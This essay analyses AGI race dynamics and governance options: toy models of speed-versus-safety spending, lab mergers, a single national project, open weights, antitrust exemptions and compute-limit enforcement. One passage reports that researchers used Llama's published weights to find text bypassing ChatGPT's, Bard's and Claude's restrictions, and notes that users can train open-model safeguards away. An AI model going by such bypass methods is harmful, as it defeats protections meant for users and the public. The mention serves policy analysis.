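In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes the firm's AGI less likely to cause a disaster, but delays it. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes.

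A toy model with invented rules shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and its chance of disaster if it wins is the fraction of its own resources it spent on speed. Only a safe victory is worth anything. If a firm with one equal rival spends a tenth more on speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about a twentieth. With nine equal rivals, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of nearly a tenth. The added danger is the same in both cases, so a firm with more rivals has more reason to spend on speed.

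If the firm spends a fraction f on speed and each of its n − 1 rivals spends g, its expected reward is

f(1 − f) / (f + (n − 1)g).

When every firm makes its best choice, they all spend (n − 1)/(2n − 1) on speed. That is 33% for two firms, 40% for three and 47% for ten, and in this version those are also the chances of disaster. (A lone firm would spend almost nothing on speed, because the toy leaves out the cost of waiting.)

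Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, each expects to lose but races anyway, because a rival's disaster would ruin it whether or not it took part. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can put more into both safety and speed, but more dangerous when the number is above it. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

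In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That should alarm anyone worried about a monopoly over computing, because a few protected companies would get both the market and the government's help. The same article describes a less worrying option, a public project that puts safety before speed and encourages private firms to be more careful. The project would have to be good enough for those firms to take seriously, which at the frontier means spending billions.

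The fixed pool of resources is a strong assumption, because a new developer often brings money that investors would otherwise have put into something else. But Gan lets each new lab bring its own compute and still finds that labs race harder when there are more of them. Both models also have the weakness of assuming that safety work can only slow a developer down.

Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gets more of the market. But if the two systems are similar, each firm can learn whether its own system is safe from the other's release. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other to experiment on the public. If the chance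 is higher still, neither releases at first, and they would make the same choice if they coordinated.

So a rival doesn't always make a firm hurry. The result in which a firm waits depends on the assumption that it can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. That is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but not for an AI that has escaped its maker's control.

### If three developers became one

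If the three labs in Gan's model merged, the equation for racing would become the equation for the common rule, because there would be nobody to beat and no other lab to bear part of the danger. The takeoff would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%.

This assumes that the merged company uses no more compute than one lab did. Research capacity in the model grows with the square root of compute, so three labs' chips would give it 1.73 times the capacity. If it still put half of them into capability research, the formula for arrival dates becomes

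2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) / 1.73 = 1.06,

and the takeoff takes about 12.5 months. To keep to 18 months, the company would have to cut its research share from 50% to about 17%.

A company without rivals would have little reason to hurry like this, but the three merged American labs would presumably still have a rival in China. If that rival were as strong as each of them, the merger would reduce the race from four labs to two. In Gan's figures, which leave out the pooled chips, the chance of catastrophe would then fall from 81% to 53%, still far above 6%. A government that had arranged the merger to beat China would also be unlikely to tolerate a takeoff of 69 months.

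The merger could also weaken the company's reasons to be careful. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a developer that could keep out all competitors would probably have less market incentive to develop AI responsibly, though still some. Choi and colleagues work out that a monopolist would choose the right time to release a system only if its share of the possible harm equaled its share of the benefit.

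Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe system is worth 60 to customers and 40 to the company, while an unsafe one causes 1,000 of harm. If the company makes a single decision about whether to release the system, release is good for society when the chance of harm is below about 9%. But if the company has to pay for only 100 of the harm, it gains from releasing whenever that chance is below about 29%. Ending the race does not narrow this gap. Liability could close it, and a merged company would have more money to pay with, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

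The merger would strengthen accountability in some ways and weaken it in others. A regulator would have one set of computers to inspect and one chief executive to question, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) mentions the argument that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. But with three companies, the regulator can compare their accounts, and rivals have the skill to find faults in each other's systems and a motive to publicise them. An engineer who reports misconduct can look for work at a competitor, and customers can leave. If the regulator shuts one company down, the other two can serve most of its users. After the merger, a shutdown would leave everyone without service, so a threat to order one would be much less credible.

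### One project, several companies or open weights

Governments could go further than a merger and put all frontier development into one project. They could also regulate several companies, or let developers release their best models for anyone to run.

| Arrangement | Who could misuse power? | Who could still race? | What if security fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | Its leaders, or the government that controls it | Other countries, and teams inside the project | The thief gets the best model anyone has, and no domestic rival has one as good |
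| Several regulated companies | Executives or the regulator, though rivals could expose them | The companies within the rules, and other countries | The thief gets one company's model, and the others can help to defend against it |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips, especially the owners of large data centres | Developers that hold back their newest models | Theft matters little, but nobody can recall a dangerous release |

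The US government might create a single project without buying any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of supplies essential to national defence. If he reserved enough computing for a government project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether he could do this is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

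The best argument for such a project is that it would stop Western companies from racing one another and make their secrets easier to guard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts both points but doubts how much they matter. Regulation might reduce racing without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine rivals' systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. And although a single project would have fewer systems to protect, it would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

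Pooling compute could ease or worsen the race with China. It might give the United States the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. But China might pool its own developers in response, try harder to steal the model's weights, or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy could use up some of the lead, and it would be politically hard to pause a project that Washington had justified as a way to beat China.

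Forethought's main objection is that a single project could gain too much power. Companies with rivals have to sell their best systems to stay in business, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself and the government. Its designers could require it to let private companies sell its services, and ban it from lobbying or buying media companies, but a project with enough power could ignore these rules or have them changed. Forethought's best guess is that one project would do more harm than good, though it describes this as very uncertain.

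The guess depends partly on an estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 50%, and that a single project would halve it, could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship.

Secrecy is not a strong argument for a single project either. The Manhattan Project was among the most closely guarded programmes of its time, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave its designs to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

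An international project would make it harder for one president to take control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a temporary coalition of democratic countries with fixed voting shares, because the first project to build AGI might become a world government. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which its author calls work in progress, includes a draft treaty.

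A coalition of democracies would leave out China, so it would do more to divide power among its members than to end the arms race. Including China would be difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed.

The drug industry is the best model for regulating several AI developers. Drug companies gain a great deal by being first to market, but they rarely compete by cutting safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that they have to test a drug thoroughly before a regulator approves it, they are liable for harm, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a good record. Most AI products, however, need no approval, and customers can seldom judge how safe they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that harms from AI may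 also be delayed or hard to trace, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. It adds that there is limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

But mistakes in medicine are usually reversible, which may not be true of AI. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks, and three years later it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims. The drug had already harmed many people, but it couldn't spread after Merck stopped selling it. A powerful AI might behave well in every test and cause irreversible harm later. Approval before training, which Forethought suggests as a way to govern several projects, would help more than lawsuits afterwards. But it would also give the approving body a say in which developers stay at the frontier, and it wouldn't bind developers abroad.

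Open weights are the strongest protection against a supplier that cuts off its customers. They also let independent researchers examine a model without its maker's permission. They would slow the race less than the instant publication in Gan's ideal case, because developers release models late and keep some research private.

The main objection to open release is that a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, and users can train its safeguards away. An open release can also weaken other companies' safeguards. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* describes how researchers in 2023 used the published weights of Meta's Llama to find text that bypassed the restrictions on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Developers have had three years to improve their defences, so the 2023 result doesn't show how well such an attack would work now.

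How many people should have a dangerous capability depends on whether one person could do the harm alone. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance of trying to use it for mass murder. With five independent holders, the chance that at least one tries is about 0.5%, but with 1,000 it is 63%. For a capability that helps people make a virus, this is a strong argument for restricting access. The argument is much weaker for a capability that helps people win elections or run companies, because the other holders can use theirs to resist. Misuse may be less likely with a single holder than with many, but nobody could stop a single holder who did misuse it.

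It would therefore make sense to restrict access to the first kind of capability and allow wide access to the second. But today's general models combine both, and open weights make it very hard to release one without the other. Wide access may also make it harder to coordinate on safety standards. *AI centralization and the One Ring* acknowledges this drawback of decentralised development, even though it is a deliberately one-sided warning about a single project.

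### Measures against both risks

Some measures could reduce both dangers without changing the number of developers. One is to make companies disclose the abilities of models they use only in-house. That would expose anyone who secretly broke an agreement to slow down. It would also make it harder for a few executives to keep a powerful system to themselves, but it could tempt close rivals to cut corners on safety. An evaluator could remove some of that temptation by telling companies only whether a rival had kept to the agreed limit. Legislators or auditors would need to know more to guard against abuse of power.

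Access to a leader's best systems would also spread power. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader would also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips.

Sharing models has a less certain effect on racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity (D/e). Sharing shortens the lead, which makes the leader less careful, but it also leaves the loser with more, which works like lower enmity. If sharing halves both, safety stays the same. If it shortens the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 but lowers enmity only from 1 to 0.8, safety falls from 0.2 to 0.125. Sharing profits, as in the windfall promise, would lower the stakes without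 shortening the lead.

Competition law could hinder joint safety rules, because rivals who agree to delay better products are doing what cartels do, whatever their motive. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed exempting AI companies from it. A commenter there preferred to make companies pay slightly more than the cost of the damage they cause, and warned that governments would also have to coordinate or end up in an arms race themselves.

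The car industry shows how an antitrust exemption could go wrong. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. An exemption for AI should therefore let companies agree on minimum safeguards or a maximum pace, but never on a maximum level of safety. It should also require them to publish the agreement, and it should expire unless a regulator renews it. The United States already has a legal tool of this kind in the Defense Production Act, the same law that might let a president reserve computing for one project. The act protects companies from antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government has approved. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

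Control over a dangerous technology can also be divided. Forethought describes a central project that would only pretrain models and test their safety. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them to the public. No company could gain by rushing a bigger training run, and the project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices. The project would still have the strongest model, though, and outsiders would have to make sure it didn't use that model for anything beyond its assigned role.

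Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands similarly agreed in a 1970 treaty to share control of uranium enrichment. Their governments jointly supervise the company Urenco and take major decisions unanimously. The arrangement has lasted more than half a century, which shows that states can share a dangerous technology. But in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. Shared control prevented any one of the three governments from misusing the plants, but it didn't prevent the theft of the designs.

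Some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and suggest an "AI cartel" to separate military uses from civilian ones. States that jointly restrict a technology in this way also decide who else may have it.

### The power of whoever controls the chips

All these agreements need a way to catch cheats. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why monitoring compute is a good way to do this. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips. Suppliers can also refuse to sell chips to someone, while an idea or a dataset is much harder to withhold. Very few companies make the best chips. A government could therefore require reports of large purchases, track where the chips go, and cut off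 supplies to a developer that exceeded a limit on training.

Such a limit could reduce racing, since a developer that trusted the count would worry less about rivals secretly racing ahead. It could also stop one company from buying most of the world's compute. But because there are few chip suppliers, the enforcer needs to control only a few companies, which gives it great power over everyone else. If thirty countries made frontier chips, a limit would be hard both to enforce and to abuse. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed controls could centralise power and intrude on privacy, and suggest exempting small amounts of compute.

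It may be hard to exempt smaller organizations from a limit on computing for long. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that better methods cut the number needed by two-thirds every year. After four years the same model would take about 1,200 chips. To keep the limit effective, the enforcer would have to inspect universities and medium-sized companies as well as a handful of very large companies, so its power would grow each year even if its purpose never changed.

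American chip rules already give the US government some control over which customers a Malaysian data centre may serve. If the United States alone enforced a worldwide limit on AI training, other countries would have to trust it not to exempt its own project.

One remedy is to divide the powers among different bodies. Inspectors could count chips without authority to switch them off, another body could set the limit, and a court could hear appeals. A shutdown or a very large training run could also require several parties to agree, an idea that Sastry and colleagues compare with the controls on nuclear weapons.

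Whether guarding against one risk makes the other worse depends partly on how many keyholders must agree to a shutdown. Suppose that each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive shutdown and a 10% chance of blocking a necessary one. With a single keyholder, both risks are 10%. If two of three keyholders must agree, both fall to 2.8%. If all three must agree, the chance of an abusive shutdown falls to 0.1%, but the chance that a necessary one is blocked rises to 27%, and each country can protect its own project by refusing to agree.

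The calculation holds only if the keyholders decide independently. The obvious candidates to join the United States are its chipmaking partners, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. All three rely on American military support, so the United States could pressure them, and China would have little reason to see their votes as a check on American power. China would trust the arrangement more if it held a key. But if any two keyholders could order a shutdown, each government would have to accept that two others might close its data centres against its will.
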